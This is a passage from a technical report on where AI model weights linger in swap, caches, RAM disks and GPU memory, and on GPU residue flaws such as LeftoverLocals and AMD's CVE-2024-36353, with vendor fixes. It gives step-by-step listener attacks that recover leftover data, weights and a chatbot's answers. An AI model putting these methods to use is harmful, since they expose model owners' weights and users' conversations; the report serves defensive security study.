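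Without encryption, pages swapped to a drive can remain there after the program has ended, until something overwrites them. Kubernetes strongly recommends encrypted swap but leaves the choice to the administrator. Encrypted swap scrambles each page before it reaches the drive. Administrators often have the system create a random key at each start and keep it only in memory, which makes the old pages unreadable after a reboot. Like drive encryption, swap encryption does not stop someone with full control of the running server from reading the pages.

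### Hibernation and virtual-machine snapshots

Hibernation writes the contents of main memory to a drive so that a computer can switch off and resume later. Memory locks do not prevent this. Servers rarely hibernate, but laptops do, so the risk arises mainly when a researcher loads a small model, or part of a large one, on a laptop.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others, and its operator can save a snapshot that includes its memory. The snapshot contains any weights in that memory at the time, pinned or not, and remains after someone deletes the virtual machine unless they delete the snapshot too. Snapshots generally leave out the memory of an accelerator that the virtual machine controls directly. An administrator of the host server can take a snapshot without an account inside the virtual machine.

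### Copies that stay in host memory

Linux normally reclaims a program's private memory when the program ends, but several kinds of copy remain.

The most common incidental copy is probably the one in the page cache. Linux uses spare memory to keep the contents of files it has read, in case a program reads them again. *Breaking the Ice* reports that in its vLLM experiments the weights were ordinarily still in this cache from earlier runs, and that the cache had to be flushed before each run that tested the drives. A server with enough spare memory can therefore hold all of a model's weights long after the model has stopped, until Linux needs the space, the machine reboots or someone flushes the cache. File permissions still apply, so an account that cannot open the weight file cannot read the cached copy either, but a captured memory image would include it.

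Processes on one machine can also share a single copy of the weights through a file in /dev/shm, a RAM disk that most Linux systems provide. The file remains after the processes exit unless one of them deletes it. If the process that should delete it crashes first, the file stays until a reboot or, inside a container, usually until the pod ends. The file's permissions determine who can open it.

Huge-page files work similarly but use memory in blocks of 2 MB or more, so the processor does less work to address large amounts of data. Linux does not swap them out. Their memory comes from a pool that the administrator has set aside, so a forgotten file may show up only as a shortage in that pool.

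AWS's memory-management program also shares a named block of memory with other software. *SageMaker Hyperpod*, the instructions for the serving tool LMCache, gives the default name as "shared_memory", and a predictable name makes the block easier to find. LMCache uses the program for intermediate results, not weights, but the same program also holds training checkpoints.

Serving systems also deliberately keep weights in host memory to restore idle models to an accelerator quickly. If the process that runs the model also holds the offloaded weights, they stay in memory only until that process exits. Systems such as ServerlessLLM instead keep model files in a store on each server, which remains in place as the processes that run models start and stop. Kim and colleagues cite a production trace in which 20–46% of ServerlessLLM's loads did not find the model in host memory, which means that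 more than half found it there. Memory is limited, and *InstantInfer* (2026) notes that operators cannot keep every model ready this way.

Kim and colleagues propose that the first server to start a model publish the weights to a pool of memory that all the servers can read directly. They tested this design on two servers with an emulated pool. The design would reduce the number of copies, but every server attached to the pool could access the remaining copy, and restarting a single server would presumably not remove it.

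Live copies on local drives, in swap and in host memory are easy to forget, but the operating system or a serving program still tracks them, so an administrator can list them, check their permissions and delete them. Residual data in freed pages have no file name or owner. Linux normally clears these pages before giving them to another program, so reading the data requires a memory image or control of the operating system. Deleting a live copy can leave its contents in memory or on disk as residual data for a while.

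The same distinction applies to accelerators. *Tangram* (2025) proposes leaving a model's weights in GPU memory after the platform has released the model, so that the next request for it can skip the transfer. The serving software tracks where these weights are so that it can reuse them, though an outside observer might mistake them for data left in uncleared memory.

### Where each copy is and what ends it

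The table assumes common default settings and no extra clean-up by the operator. The machine's administrator can read nearly all of these copies, so the last column lists who else can. When a machine is reassigned to another user, the copies on its drives remain unless the operator wipes or replaces the drives.

| Location | Typical share of the model | What ends the copy | Who else can read it |
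|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint on a RAM disk | One machine's shard, often a peer's too | A newer checkpoint, removal of the RAM disk, or a reboot | The training job and the replication software; possibly a later job |
| Checkpoint on a local NVMe drive | The same | A newer checkpoint; otherwise nothing until deletion or a wipe | The job's account; whoever obtains an unencrypted drive |
| Download cache | Whole model, sometimes several versions | Nothing until a user deletes it | The user who downloaded it; whoever obtains an unencrypted drive |
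| Container image | Whole model | Image clean-up, some time after the last pod ends | Pods that mount the image |
| Interrupted download or conversion | Anything up to nearly all | Often nothing | The account that ran the tool |
| Quantized version | Whole model at lower precision | Nothing until deletion | Accounts with permission to read the file |
| Cache of compiled code | Usually none | Nothing until deletion | The serving account |
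| Swap | Around 1% or less under LimitedSwap; possibly more elsewhere | Overwriting; a reboot if the key is random and temporary | Whoever obtains an unencrypted drive |
| Hibernation file or virtual-machine snapshot | Whatever was in host memory | Deletion or overwriting | Administrators of the host or the snapshot store |
| File in /dev/shm or huge pages | Up to the whole model | Deletion, a reboot, or often the end of the pod | Accounts with permission to read the file |
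| Page cache | Up to the whole model | Demand for memory, a flush, or a reboot | Accounts with permission to read the original file |
| Serving system's store in host memory | Whole models, often several | Removal to make room, exit of the store, or a reboot | The serving system's account |

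## Experiments on accelerator memory left uncleared

When a program releases memory, the system usually marks the space as free without erasing its contents. This is fairly safe for host memory, which Linux normally clears before another program gets it. Zhou, Diao and colleagues pointed out in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) that GPUs did not guarantee this. A program that reserved global memory and read it before writing to it could find another program's data there.

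The operating system has little control over whether accelerator memory is cleared. The GPU driver allocates this memory to programs, and NVIDIA's driver was closed source, so outsiders could not inspect its code to see what it erased. In *CUDA Leaks* (2013), Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani suspected that manufacturers skipped the erasing to gain speed. They and others tested GPUs by having one program write known data and a second program look for it.

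### What came back from two early NVIDIA cards

Di Pietro and colleagues used a Tesla C2050, a scientific computing card with 5 GB of global memory, and a GeForce GT 640, a consumer card with 2 GB. Their programs ran without administrator rights and used only standard commands from CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs. The test of global memory had four steps.

1. The first program reserved space for four lists of 64 KB each, filled two of them with consecutive numbers and had the GPU copy these into the other two.
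2. It then exited without erasing anything.
3. The second program reserved four lists of the same size and wrote nothing into them.
4. It ran the same copying code and transferred the last two lists to host memory.

The second program recovered exactly the numbers the first had written if it reserved the same amount of memory, but only part of them otherwise. Presumably the driver tended to allocate the same space for identical requests. Someone seeking a model's weights could match the original request by starting the same serving program with the same settings, or could request all the free memory at once.

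The experiments on shared memory (local memory in OpenCL's terms) and on registers gave different results.

| Memory | What the second program read | When it worked | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global memory | Everything, or part if it reserved a different amount | After the first program had exited | Both |
| Shared memory | Everything, in the original order | Only while the first program was still running | Both |
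| Registers that overflow into global memory | Scattered parts of the first program's global memory | While the first program still owned that memory | GT 640 only |

In the shared-memory test, the two programs took turns on the GPU, each running its GPU kernel 50 times. The second program recovered the full 48 KB or 16 KB that the test used on each compute unit. NVIDIA's software zeroed shared memory before the first program exited, so no data remained after the exit.

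The register experiment exploited a feature called spilling. If a GPU kernel declares more registers than the chip can provide, the surplus goes into global memory. The second program declared thousands of registers and read them without first writing to them. On the GT 640, some of the overflow space was memory that the first program was still using. The number of exposed locations grew steadily, from about 32,000 after 1,000 attempts to 320,000 after 10,000. They were 32 bytes apart and a register holds four bytes, so the second program could read about an eighth of the data in the area, but could not change it. Di Pietro and colleagues thought a driver bug was the likely cause. Strictly, this was a failure to separate two running programs, not a case of residual data.

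Registers can also hold leftover data. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) describes how an attacker can collect it. The attacker writes a GPU kernel that divides its work into the same number and size of groups as the victim's, so that the chip assigns registers in the same pattern. The kernel then reads the registers before storing anything in them. Even on a current chip, this would recover at most 256 KB of temporary data from each compute unit.

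### Searching for a secret

Di Pietro and colleagues also attacked a real encryption program, which repeatedly encrypted a 4 KB text on the GPU with a 16-byte key. Meanwhile, a second program reserved all the global memory it could get and searched it. The researchers ran 50 rounds of 100 searches on each card, rebooting after each round. A search found the whole text or part of the key 30% of the time on the GT 640 and 12% on the C2050.

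The attacker could read only the final state of the previous program's memory. The input text survived because the encryption program wrote its output elsewhere. Weights would survive for a similar reason, since a serving program reads them but never changes them. They are still complete when the program exits, but by then most of its intermediate results have been overwritten many times.

The test was easier than a real theft in one respect, because the searching program had been given the text and the key in advance. A thief would have to recognise unfamiliar data, which Zhou and colleagues showed was possible for images. Their program filled the GPU's memory with a fixed value, waited in the background until the amount of free memory rose, and copied the data another application had just released. It split the copy into 4 KB blocks, discarded those that were blank or still contained the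 fixed value, and joined neighbouring blocks. To recognise pixels, it checked whether every fourth byte had one of the values typical of transparency settings. It then worked out the width of each picture from the similarity between neighbouring rows.

The method recovered images, text and numerical data left by Google Chrome, Adobe Reader, the image editor GIMP and the mathematics program Matlab. The fragments from Chrome included web addresses, an account name and email titles. According to Mittal and colleagues, earlier work by Lee and colleagues could only match leftover data against a list of known web pages, because the graphics software stored page images in a rearranged order. Zhou and colleagues found the bytes still in their original order in the applications they tested. Byte order matters for weights too, because a shard in its original order is much easier to use than one in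 pieces.

### Reboots, resets and virtual machines

Cloud companies often assign a whole GPU to one customer's virtual machine and later to another's. The GPU stays powered in between because the physical server does not shut down. Zhou and colleagues reported that their attack also worked on virtual machines.

Maurice and colleagues tested more systematically which events erase global memory. According to Mittal and colleagues' summary, one program wrote known strings and another searched for them after a change of user, a reset or some other event. The results depended on whether the card's error-correcting code (ECC) was on. ECC stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair memory errors.

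| Event between writing and searching | ECC on | ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| Another user takes over | Data found | Data found |
| Restart without cutting the power | Nothing found | Data found |
| GPU reset | Nothing found | Data found |
| A new virtual machine replaces the old one | Nothing found | Data found |
| Restart with the power cut | Nothing found | Nothing found |

The erasure was a side effect of ECC, not a security measure. It didn't help when one user's program followed another's without a restart, which is the most common case. Bellekens and colleagues, whom the survey also covers, found that a reset did not clear leftover data from server, consumer or mobile GPUs. This conflicts with the ECC results for resets, though the cards' settings may explain the difference.

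An administrator could also read the memory through the hardware's configuration interface, bypassing the driver's access controls. Clearing memory when the driver allocates it to a new program does not prevent this, because the administrator can read the memory without allocating it. The driver would have to clear the memory as soon as a program released it.

All of these cards are now about ten years old or older, and the experiments used tiny amounts of data. The four lists in the global-memory test came to 256 KB, while one accelerator in a DGX B300 has 288 GB of memory, over a million times as much. None of the experiments planted or recovered the weights of a large model. A shard of a large model would fill most of an accelerator's memory, so any later program that used a modest amount of memory would overwrite part of the shard.

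The program reading the leftover memory also had to run on the same device as the victim's program, usually soon afterwards. Many developers reserve whole servers for months, so the next program on a given accelerator is likely to be their own. In that setting, the threat comes mainly from insiders and intruders who can start jobs but cannot open the weight files. Strangers become a concern when the cloud company takes back a rented server and gives it to another customer.

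### What NVIDIA and AMD changed

There is little public evidence about whether NVIDIA's newer products clear memory. In a forum thread, *What are the initialised values of numba.cuda.device_array()?*, a user found that newly reserved GPU memory was full of zeros. Another replied, from memory, that NVIDIA's allocation function scrubs memory to prevent leaks between users or processes. These posts suggest that the behaviour in *CUDA Leaks* has changed, but they offer only one user's check and another's recollection, not a controlled test on a data-centre chip. NVIDIA explicitly says that in confidential-computing mode, a GPU whose protected session has ended will not start another until a reset has scrubbed it.

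AMD's drivers left data behind for longer. Cherepanov (2019) ran a small OpenCL program that added numbers on an AMD Vega card, then changed it to multiply them and calculate only the first result. When he ran the changed program, the first value was a product, but the rest were still the sums from the previous run. He guessed that other users could read such values too, but did not test this with a second user.

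### Leftover global memory on AMD GPUs

AMD confirmed the general problem in February 2025 in a security bulletin, *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* (AMD-SB-6019). AMD reported that its Linux drivers did not sufficiently clear global memory, so a malicious program could read values that another program had left on the same GPU. It rated the flaw, publicly catalogued as CVE-2024-36353, as medium severity, at 6.5 out of 10. An attacker needed only an ordinary account on the machine. The bulletin credits two groups, one of which included researchers from Trail of Bits. A revision in January 2026 changed only these credits.

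Uncleared global memory exposes weights more directly than a leak of local memory, such as the one Trail of Bits found on AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs. On most GPUs, local memory holds only tens of kilobytes per compute unit, and its contents change constantly. Global memory holds an accelerator's entire shard of the weights. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that serving software places the weights in large continuous regions, in the order it will use them. A program that inherited this memory uncleared could copy a large part of the shard in one pass, instead of catching fragments while the model was running.

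The flaw mostly affected Radeon graphics cards and processors with built-in graphics. AMD listed its Instinct data-centre accelerators from the MI100 to the MI300X as unaffected, and said it did not believe the flaw affected products using ROCm, its software for AI and scientific computing. It told owners of three other data-centre cards, the Radeon PRO V520, V620 and V710, to contact the company. The list does not mention newer accelerators such as the MI355X. The flaw therefore mattered most for people who ran smaller models on workstations, and much less for the clusters that serve the largest models.

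The bulletin does not explain why the Instinct chips were unaffected, but an earlier change to the Linux driver points to a likely reason. In *drm/amdgpu: Wipe all VRAM on free when RAS is enabled*, the AMD engineer Kuehling extended the wiping of global memory (VRAM) on chips with certain reliability features. These chips mark damaged data as "poison", and the marks could pass from one program to the next through uncleared memory. Kuehling notes that AMD's compute driver, which ROCm uses, had long been wiping released memory. Like ECC on the older NVIDIA cards, this extension protected users' data as a by-product of error handling.

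The compute driver wiped memory on release but did not clear it again before allocating it, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-46229* (2026). The problem began in Linux 5.4 and was fixed in version 7.1 and in updates to several older versions. The leftover data were remnants of page tables, the driver's records of where data are in memory. They caused crashes when accelerators exchanged data, because the communication software expected zeros. Page tables contain no weights, and a model's weights would have remained only if the wipe on release had also failed.

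### A fix that could skip the wiping

Linux 6.10 contained AMD's main fix for ordinary graphics memory. In *drm/amdgpu: Enable clear page functionality*, Paneer Selvam (2024), another AMD engineer, changed the driver to clear memory on release and record which blocks were already clear. The driver saves time by skipping those blocks later, but if the record wrongly marks a block as clear, the driver skips it while it still contains data.

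The bug report *drm_buddy clear page tracking sometimes returns non-zeroed pages* describes video games that displayed incorrectly or froze because memory that should have been zeroed contained other values. The person who filed it reproduced the fault on a computer with a Radeon 6650 XT but not on two others, and traced it to the new feature for tracking cleared pages.

In May 2025 the developer Vock (2025) suggested that the driver kept a block of memory marked as clear after a program had written to it, so it could later skip the wipe and pass the contents to another program. She thought this affected the buffers of all ordinary programs. Paneer Selvam disagreed, replying that the normal release step always clears the memory and that the problem arose only when this step did not run and the mark stayed in place. In June he submitted a correction, *drm/amdgpu: Dirty cleared blocks on free*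 (Paneer Selvam, 2025), which removes the mark in that case. The games had read a repeated value, not recognisable data from another program, so the reports do not show how much the bug could have leaked.

In *drm/amdgpu: always allocate cleared VRAM for GEM allocations*, AMD's Deucher also made the driver clear graphics memory before giving it to any program, which slows allocation. Phoronix's *AMD "Cleaner Shader" Coming For GFX11.0.3 GPUs To Help Ensure User/App Isolation* describes a small program that some AMD GPUs run after each workload to clear leftover data before the next one starts.

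According to AMD's bulletin, the flaw is mitigated from Linux 6.10, but the correction to the record came a year after Paneer Selvam's first patch. The kernel version is therefore weak evidence that a particular machine clears its memory. An operator can check by repeating the old experiment, in which one program fills most of an accelerator's memory with a known pattern and another, run under a different account, searches for it.

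### Reuse inside one serving program

Drivers clear memory when it passes from one program to another, but not when a program reuses its own memory, as serving software constantly does. Programs such as vLLM and SGLang reserve one large area of global memory at the start, divide it into blocks and assign these to users' requests. The blocks hold the KV cache, which consists of intermediate results saved from text the model has already processed. When a request ends, the software gives its blocks to another request without clearing them.

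This is safe as long as the software writes to each block before reading it. Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KVGuard*, collected 29 past bugs in how vLLM and SGLang handled these blocks, and nine involved reading data the current request had never written. Their checking tool found eight more bugs in current versions, including one of this kind. In a vLLM case, the software moved part of the cache to host memory and later restored only one of the two blocks a request needed. It treated both as complete, so the model used whatever the other block already contained.

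Ordinary tools for finding memory errors miss these bugs because every read stays inside an area that the program owns. *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (2026) presents a benchmark for such tools that includes the simpler form of the error, in which a program reads uninitialised global memory that it has reserved in one of several ways. The benchmark's developers could not reliably establish the correct answers for the same error in shared memory.

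The leftover data in *KVGuard* comes from other users' requests, not from the weights, which the serving program keeps elsewhere. The model processes this data as if it belonged to the conversation, so the user whose request triggers the bug usually gets a garbled answer rather than the raw bytes. If a serving program unloads one model and loads another, the new model's cache could presumably occupy space that held the first model's weights. Only code already running inside the serving program could read the leftover weights directly, and that code would have had access to them while the first model was in use.

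## LeftoverLocals: what the experiment recovered and what it shows about weights

In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969), a flaw in GPUs from several manufacturers. It let one program read data that another had left in local memory, the small scratch area inside each compute unit. Early studies of leaks between GPU programs had not looked at AI models, but Sorensen and Khlaaf used this leak to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user.

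Some of the data leaked in the LeftoverLocals experiment would have been model weights, but the amount was small. The attack worked only because anyone could download the rest of the model.

### The writer and the listener

The programming standards don't guarantee that data in local memory will survive once a GPU kernel ends, so programmers save anything they want to keep elsewhere. Some manufacturers did not erase the data left there.

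GPUs generally complete one program's kernel before starting another's, because most kernels finish very quickly and interrupting one adds significant overhead. The second kernel may then be able to read data the first one left in local memory. Trail of Bits tested for this with two small programs, a writer and a listener.

1. The writer fills all of the GPU's local memory with a known value, such as 123, and its GPU kernel ends.
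2. The listener's GPU kernel starts, reserves as much local memory as it can and writes nothing to it.
3. The listener copies whatever is already there into its own global memory.
4. The listener's host program searches the copy for the known value.

Both programs keep repeating their part. If the listener reliably finds the value, the GPU leaks. The main difficulty was that compilers, which translate the code for the GPU, tend to remove reads of memory that a program has never written to, because such reads make no sense in a normal program. The researchers found ways to prevent this by trial and error. A working listener can still be under ten lines long, and it needs only ordinary permission to run programs on the GPU.

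### Which devices leaked

Trail of Bits wrote versions of the test for Linux, Windows, Android and Apple devices. It reported testing 11 devices from seven GPU manufacturers, but its lists include 14 devices, eight of which leaked data.

| GPU manufacturer | Devices on the lists | What the listener found |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Radeon RX 7900 XT and RX 6700 XT graphics cards; Ryzen 7 5700G processor with built-in graphics | The writer's value |
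| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro; third-generation iPad Air; MacBook Air with M2 chip | The writer's value |
| Qualcomm | Two phones | The writer's value |
| Arm | Two phones and a tablet | Other values, not zero |
| NVIDIA | GeForce RTX 4070 graphics card | Only zeros |
| Intel | One small desktop computer | Only zeros |
| Imagination | One phone | Only zeros |

Arm investigated the unexplained values and told CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, that they came from memory the listener itself had used earlier. It said that no data had leaked between programs.

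Trail of Bits found no leak on the Imagination GPU it tested, but two days before publication, Google told it that it had seen the leak on other Imagination GPUs. A clean result on one device is therefore weak evidence about a manufacturer's other products, and Trail of Bits tested only one device each from NVIDIA and Intel. NVIDIA confirmed that its products were unaffected, but Intel never replied.

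All 14 devices were phones, tablets, personal computers or consumer graphics cards. Trail of Bits did not test any of the accelerators that companies use to serve large models. The evidence that some of those accelerators leaked comes from AMD, which later listed its data-centre products as needing a fix.

### How the attack reconstructed a conversation

Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on a Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop graphics card. The victim chatted with WizardLM, a public language model with 7 billion parameters, through llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. During the chat, the attacker ran a listener on the same GPU.

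The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker identifies the model. WizardLM has about 33 layers, and in each of them the GPU multiplies a large matrix, or grid, of weights by the data being processed. The matrices are far too big for local memory, so the software processes them a few small blocks, or tiles, at a time. Some tiles remain in local memory when a layer's GPU kernel ends. An attacker who collects enough of them can compare them with public models until one matches, then download that model.

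In the second stage, the attacker recovers the text. The model's last step, the output layer, multiplies a list of 4,096 numbers by a matrix of 32,001 by 4,096 weights to produce a score for each of the 32,001 tokens in the model's vocabulary. These scores determine the next token of the answer. The matrix is the same for every conversation, and the attacker already has it from the downloaded copy. Only the list depends on the conversation, and it is short enough to fit in local memory. The attacker takes the list, repeats the multiplication and obtains the token.

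The researchers recognised the list by looking for a block of decimal numbers that had the right length and zeros on either side. This pattern identified the output layer nearly every time in their tests, though they expected other models and GPUs to need a different one.

The reconstructed answers were readable but had some errors. If the listener ran twice in a row, it recorded the same token twice, and if it ran at the wrong moment, it missed one. Sometimes it misidentified other data as the output layer and printed a junk token. It could also recover a slightly damaged list, which produced a related word, in one example "Facebook" instead of the name of something similar.

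The result is less general than it first appears because the researchers wrote their own replacement for llama.cpp's routine for multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers. The original routine stored partial sums in local memory, not the list itself, so the listener could not simply have copied the list. Trail of Bits described its replacement as closer to normal good practice. It thought an attacker could get the same result from the partial sums with more mathematics, but did not demonstrate this.

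Trail of Bits calculated how much weight data an attacker could collect, judged that it was enough to identify a public model, and assumed that the matching would be straightforward. It did not report how many weights its listener recovered or how accurately they matched the original file. The demonstration is strong evidence that conversations can leak, but the figures for weights are estimates.

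### How much of the model was exposed

Trail of Bits reported that the flaw leaked about 5.5 MB each time a GPU kernel ran and 181 MB for each query. The first figure is the total local memory of the RX 7900 XT, which has 84 compute units with 64 KB each. Multiplying it by 33 layers gives the second. This is the most that could leak in one pass through the model, if the listener ran after every layer and found local memory full each time.

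Only about half of this would be weights, because the tiles of data being processed take up the other half. Trail of Bits put the share of weights at 2.5 MB per layer:

2.5 MB × 33 layers ≈ 80 MB

The model file is roughly 4.7 GB, so 80 MB is about 1.7% of it. In a 2024 talk, Sorensen rounded the figure for each layer up to 3 MB, which would bring the total to about 100 MB, or 2%.

The true share is probably lower. The file stores each weight in about five bits, but software usually expands such weights into a larger format before multiplying them. If each weight took four bytes in local memory, 80 MB would contain 20 million weights, or 0.3% of the model's 7 billion. At two bytes each, the share would be 0.6%.

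The same uncertainty affects the figures for the output layer. Trail of Bits put its weights at 128 MB and its input at 4 KB, or about one byte per number. As ordinary four-byte numbers, they would take up about 524 MB and 16 KB. The attack would work either way, since a 16 KB input still fits in a compute unit's 64 KB. The weights, which one of Sorensen's slides described as "too big to steal", are too large at either size.

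An attacker who recovered only 1% or 2% of WizardLM's weights could download the rest from the public copy. With the same share of an unreleased model, the attacker could not get the remaining weights or complete even the second stage, because turning the stolen list into words requires the output layer's weights. Trail of Bits therefore warned that people who run openly published models were particularly exposed. For a developer of closed models, the leak of users' data was potentially serious on affected GPUs, but the experiment did not show a way to steal the model.

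### Could a thief collect the rest over many queries?

A patient attacker might try to collect a different 1% or 2% each time. No published experiment appears to have tested this on LeftoverLocals or any similar later flaw.

If every pass through the model exposed 80 MB of weights that the thief didn't already have, about 60 passes would cover the 4.7 GB file. If the pieces were random, many would be repeats, and the thief would need roughly 480 passes to find them all. At 80 MB per pass, a model with 2 TB of weights would take at least 25,000 passes, though a server with more and larger chips would expose more at a time. A popular service runs its model far more than 25,000 times, so the number of passes wouldn't by itself stop a thief.

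There are better reasons to doubt that it would work. The listener can read only what remains in local memory when a GPU kernel ends, which is the last tile that each compute unit handled. Software generally divides the same multiplication the same way each time, so the same tiles may remain after every query. Most of the weights would then always be overwritten before the listener could read them. Prompts of different lengths might change how the software divides the work, but nobody has measured how much this would help.

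Weights also don't always pass through local memory. When a model reads a prompt, it can process many tokens together, and the software stores tiles of both weights and data in local memory. When it writes an answer for a single user, it processes one token at a time, and the fastest method is often to keep only the short list of inputs there, as Trail of Bits' replacement routine did. A long answer might therefore expose plenty of the conversation but few new weights. Services that combine many users' requests process more tokens at once, so they may expose more weights.

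A listener that collected weights would also be slower, because it would have to copy all of local memory after every layer. The one in the demonstration read only a small amount of memory, with few threads, so that it finished quickly and missed few tokens. A slower listener would presumably miss more data, and it might slow the victim's program enough for someone to notice.

Finally, the thief would have to work out where each tile belonged. They could search a public model's weights file for a match, but for an unreleased model they would have only clues such as the order in which the tiles appeared and the compute unit each came from.

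### Who could run a listener

The listener has to run on the same GPU as the victim's program at the same time. A person who rents a server the day after someone else used it would therefore find nothing useful in local memory, although global memory may still contain a model after the service has stopped.

Trail of Bits saw the leak on multi-user Linux servers and on Windows and Mac computers. The leak also occurred between Docker containers, which many operators use to isolate programs. Containers separate files and processes on the host, but two containers that use the same GPU share its local memory.

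Large cloud companies were less exposed. Trail of Bits thought it unlikely that providers such as AWS and Azure let different customers share a GPU in this way. Where customers share one, virtual GPU products from NVIDIA and AMD divide the chip physically, so each customer has separate compute units. But the researchers could not confirm that all cloud systems were safe, because providers publish too little about those systems.

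On phones, the researchers could not run a listener in the background while another app used the GPU. The attack worked only if the two apps were side by side on the screen or the user switched quickly between them. Websites could not exploit the flaw because WebGPU, a standard that lets web pages run GPU kernels, clears local memory first. The researchers' test page read only zeros, even on devices that leaked in other ways.

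A company that serves a closed model usually has the whole server to itself, so the threat, as with leftover global memory, comes mainly from insiders and intruders. Many of them would have easier ways to get the weights. The flaw would mainly help someone who is allowed to run GPU jobs but not to open the weight files, such as a researcher on a shared cluster.

### Why nobody had noticed

LeftoverLocals is better evidence about how manufacturers clear memory than about stolen weights. Three large manufacturers had failed to clear memory on several generations of hardware and with different software, and a fourth turned out to have done the same. NVIDIA's GPUs had leaked in a similar way a decade earlier, and Trail of Bits suggested that the studies revealing those leaks might explain why NVIDIA's newer card did not leak.

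The rules that manufacturers followed were vague. The specification for Vulkan, one of the main standards for GPU programming, requires GPU software to respect the operating system's separation between processes, but only as a general principle. Trail of Bits knew of no shared security specification for GPUs and no standard set of tests for leaks like this one. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024), the entry for the flaw from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions of the OpenCL and Vulkan standards among the vulnerable products, alongside the chips.

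Users had little chance of finding the problem themselves. Systems don't log reads of leftover local memory, and most people who run a model can't tell whether it uses local memory, because the code that does so is deep inside mathematical libraries.

This also made it hard for users to protect themselves. Trail of Bits advised developers to have every GPU kernel overwrite its local memory with zeros before it ends, which would mean finding and changing each kernel a model uses, including those in other people's libraries. The compiler might then remove the new instructions because the program never reads the zeros. Checking the result is difficult because few tools can analyse compiled GPU programs. A simpler defence is not to share the GPU with anyone untrusted.

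### AMD's repairs

Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers, already cleared local memory on AMD chips by running a small program after each GPU kernel. But the clearing program was itself a separate kernel, so a listener already in the queue could run after the victim's kernel and before the memory was cleared. Trail of Bits found the leak on two AMD devices that used Mesa. It argued that the GPU has to treat the calculation and the clearing as a single step that no other program can interrupt.

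AMD built its own fix around this idea. *GPU Memory Leaks*, AMD's security bulletin on the flaw, says the company created a new mode that stops programs from running on the GPU in parallel and clears data between them. The bulletin mentions only registers, but the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation* says the mode clears both local memory and registers, using a program called a cleaner shader. When an administrator triggers the cleaner shader by hand, it finishes before any new task can start, which closes the gap that Mesa left open.

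The mode is off by default, and an administrator has to turn it on. AMD warned that it would slow down GPUs that normally run several programs at once, and that the clearing itself has a smaller effect on performance. The slowdown would be greatest on shared clusters, which need the mode most. A server that runs one model on all its GPUs would lose little performance, but it also has the least need for the mode.

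On Linux, an administrator turns the mode on by writing a 1 to a control file called enforce_isolation. If the GPU can be divided into sections, the file has a separate position for each section's setting. The setting normally lasts only until the machine restarts. Anyone with administrator rights can also turn the mode off by writing a 0, so it doesn't protect against them. For single-user computers, the documentation suggests the alternative of running the cleaner shader once, when the user logs out.

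AMD had known about the flaw since September 2023 but did not release the first fixes until May 2024, and the rest followed over more than a year. According to a note in Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024), AMD first planned to give more information in March 2024. In his talk that year, Sorensen said AMD was aiming for a patch at the end of April. Unlike the global-memory flaw that AMD disclosed in 2025, this one affected the Instinct accelerators that companies use for large models.

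| Accelerator | Fix for leaks between virtual machines | Fix for leaks between programs on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| MI300X | Driver update, May 2024 | ROCm 6.2.4 |
| MI300A | Not applicable | ROCm 6.2.4 |
| MI250 | Not applicable | ROCm 6.3.1 |
| MI210 | Driver and firmware update, June 2025 | ROCm 6.3.1 |
| MI100 | Contact AMD | Contact AMD |

AMD added the fixes for the MI300 models to its bulletin in November 2024. According to its release notes for ROCm 6.2.4, which Linux Compatible reposted, this version also repaired the command that turns on the isolation mode. An administrator who had tried the command on an earlier version may have believed the mode was on when it was not. The bulletin does not show whether newer accelerators such as the MI355X need the mode, because it does not list them.

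Owners of consumer cards waited longer. The Windows fix for the RX 7900 XT, the card used in the demonstration, came out on 5 June 2025, nearly 17 months after the disclosure. When AMD last revised the bulletin, in July 2025, it was still aiming to release Windows fixes in October for several older series, including the RX 6700 XT's.

AMD's engineers were still adding the cleaner shader to Linux for older chips in May 2025, when *drm/amdgpu/gfx10* (Shanmugam, 2025) supplied it for one such family.

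It is hard to tell how many machines have the fix. In July 2024, Ubuntu still described all its listed versions as vulnerable, with the fix deferred. The entry for the flaw in Red Hat's bug tracker, *CVE-2023-4969 hw* (Keshri, 2023), was still marked "new" in September 2025. These entries may be out of date, and administrators can install AMD's drivers separately. But even an up-to-date machine leaks if nobody has turned the mode on, and there are no public figures on how many operators have.

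### How the other companies responded

Trail of Bits tried to reach Apple through CERT/CC from September 2023 and got a reply on 13 January 2024, three days before publication. Apple said that its M3 and A17 chips contained fixes. Trail of Bits had repeated its test on some Apple devices on 10 January. The third-generation iPad Air no longer leaked, but the MacBook Air with an M2 chip still did. The iPad result suggests that Apple had also fixed some older devices through software. Sorensen still listed the M2 as unpatched in a talk later that year. Apple has not published a list of the older devices it fixed.

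Qualcomm released a firmware update that fixed some of its devices, though the update still had to reach users. Trail of Bits warned that other Qualcomm devices might remain vulnerable. Google included protections for AMD and Qualcomm chips in the ChromeOS versions it released on the day of the disclosure.

Imagination Technologies (2023) added LeftoverLocals to its public list of driver flaws in January 2024 and reported that versions of its driver kit up to 23.2 were affected. It had sent a corrected version to its customers in December 2023. These are mostly makers of phones and other devices, who have to pass the fix on.

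NVIDIA investigated and confirmed in September 2023 that its products were unaffected. In its one-sentence statement to CERT/CC, it did not explain how its GPUs clear local memory or which products it checked. Microsoft closed the case, saying the behaviour was "by design", without explaining which behaviour it meant.

The Khronos Group, the industry body that maintains OpenCL and Vulkan, welcomed the research and said it was exploring changes to its specifications and to the conformance tests that manufacturers' products have to pass. A conformance test for the leak would be the most useful change, because it would check every new GPU and driver before release, but Khronos did not promise one in its statement.

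### Tests since 2024

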